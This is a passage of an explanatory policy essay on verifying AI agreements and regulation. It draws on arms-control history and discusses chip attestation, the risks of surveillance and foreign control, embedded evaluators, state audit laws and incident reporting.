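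Sceptics can answer that states work out how to verify a treaty once they want one. For decades the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory as a cover for spying. It accepted American inspectors at its missile factory after Mikhail Gorbachev decided that he wanted an agreement, not because guards, fences and X-ray machines had improved. Some treaties have no verification. The ban on biological weapons has none partly because the great powers, which had nuclear weapons to fall back on, thought that secret violations would not seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues concede that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. If governments see advanced AI as that kind of technology, better verification tools may not persuade them to restrain it.

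The ban on nuclear tests shows both the value of developing verification tools early and the limits of what they can do. An international group of scientists began planning a worldwide network of earthquake sensors in 1976, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Their work gave negotiators a tested design, and the network later detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty has still not come into force, because several countries whose approval it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

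Early investment is easier to justify when a tool has other users in the meantime. Harack expects companies to want many of the same checks, to show customers which model is answering or prove that they delete private data. A single system could also provide evidence of compliance with company standards, national laws and treaties. This argument works well for attestation and privacy-preserving tests but is much weaker for network taps and jointly guarded rooms, which few companies would install without an agreement. Governments would have to pay for those themselves and accept that they might never use them.

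### Surveillance, exclusion and foreign control

The better a tool is at showing what happens on a computer, the more useful it is to a government that wants to spy on the computer's users. Privacy-preserving methods only partly solve this, because they limit what the verifier learns beyond the answer to a question but not which questions a government may ask. With a different list of banned subjects, a method for proving that nobody has used a model to design a weapon could prove that nobody has used it to criticise the president.

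These tools could also let one country control another's computers. Harack suggests that countries exporting AI could provide "fine-grained and scalable governance" of the systems they sell. A country that buys these systems may see this as a foreign government deciding what its own hospitals, universities and army may compute. The threat is greatest with chips that need a regularly renewed certificate, because the signer can stop renewing it during a trade dispute.

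Designers have several answers. Both sides can inspect the checking code before it runs, and Harack points out that code, unlike a human inspector, can be written to retain only the result. Sensitive checks could take place in a data centre that both sides oversee. Harack and colleagues also describe a way to monitor hardware strictly while hiding its location, so that a military could prove how it used its chips without helping an enemy target them.

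Changes to the rules need protection as well. A chip could be designed to accept a new rule only if, say, three of five governments had signed it. No single government could then shut down another's chips, though three allies still could. The choice of signers matters too. Both agencies chosen to hold the Clipper chip's keys belonged to the US government, so foreign customers had no reason to feel safer.

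These protections work best between states that can refuse to take part. China and the United States could each insist on examining the code. A small country that needs foreign chips has much less bargaining power, and a citizen has almost none against their own government. A law that limits what the authorities may check protects citizens better, if courts are willing to enforce it.

Verification can also exclude people by making it too expensive to take part. California's and New York's laws on leading AI developers try to avoid this by tying their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. A large customer might demand the same paperwork from every supplier. A requirement to use certified chips could do more damage, because it would apply to university laboratories and poorer countries regardless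 of their income.

### Evaluators, audits and incident reports

Several of these problems call for someone inside the company who can ask what the instruments aren't measuring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes that American law require "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. He would combine them with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

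Outsiders with such access may see figures that a company keeps from the public. METR, an independent evaluation group, has written a report on Anthropic that is public only in redacted form. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information but strongly suspects that the full version contains Anthropic's perplexity scores. A record of every chip in Anthropic's data centres would not reveal such scores. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluators' judgement.

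American states have chosen less intrusive methods. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require leading developers to publish a safety framework, and argues for regular risk reports and independent evaluation as well. Illinois went further in July 2026 with what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

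| Method | Legal position in December 2026 | What it can uncover |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Abandoned tests, staff doubts and projects that nobody declared |
| Independent audits | Required every year in Illinois from 2028 | Whether staff follow the safety procedures that the company published |
| Incident reports | Due within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York from January 2027 | Failures that no test predicted |
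| Whistleblower protection | In force in California | Deception that managers hide from auditors |

All four depend on human judgement, which a cryptographic tool can't supply. An auditor can ask why a team cancelled a safety test, decide that the explanation is weak and interview someone else. A log would at most record the cancellation. But auditors can also miss things, come to sympathise with the company they are auditing, or depend on it for their next contract, as the laboratories that tested European cars did. Amodei's plan therefore needs rules on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether the company can dismiss them.

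The input problem is especially simple for incident reports, because the company decides whether something counts as an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes some under-reporting in Europe to uncertainty about what the law's definition covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. New York's fines may not change such decisions much. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

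Cryptographic tools could make the human methods harder to evade. A company that regularly timestamped the hashes of its internal incident logs could not rewrite the logs undetected after learning that an investigator was coming. Attestation could show whether customers are using the same model that an evaluator examined, which the evaluator may be unable to tell even after months of work.
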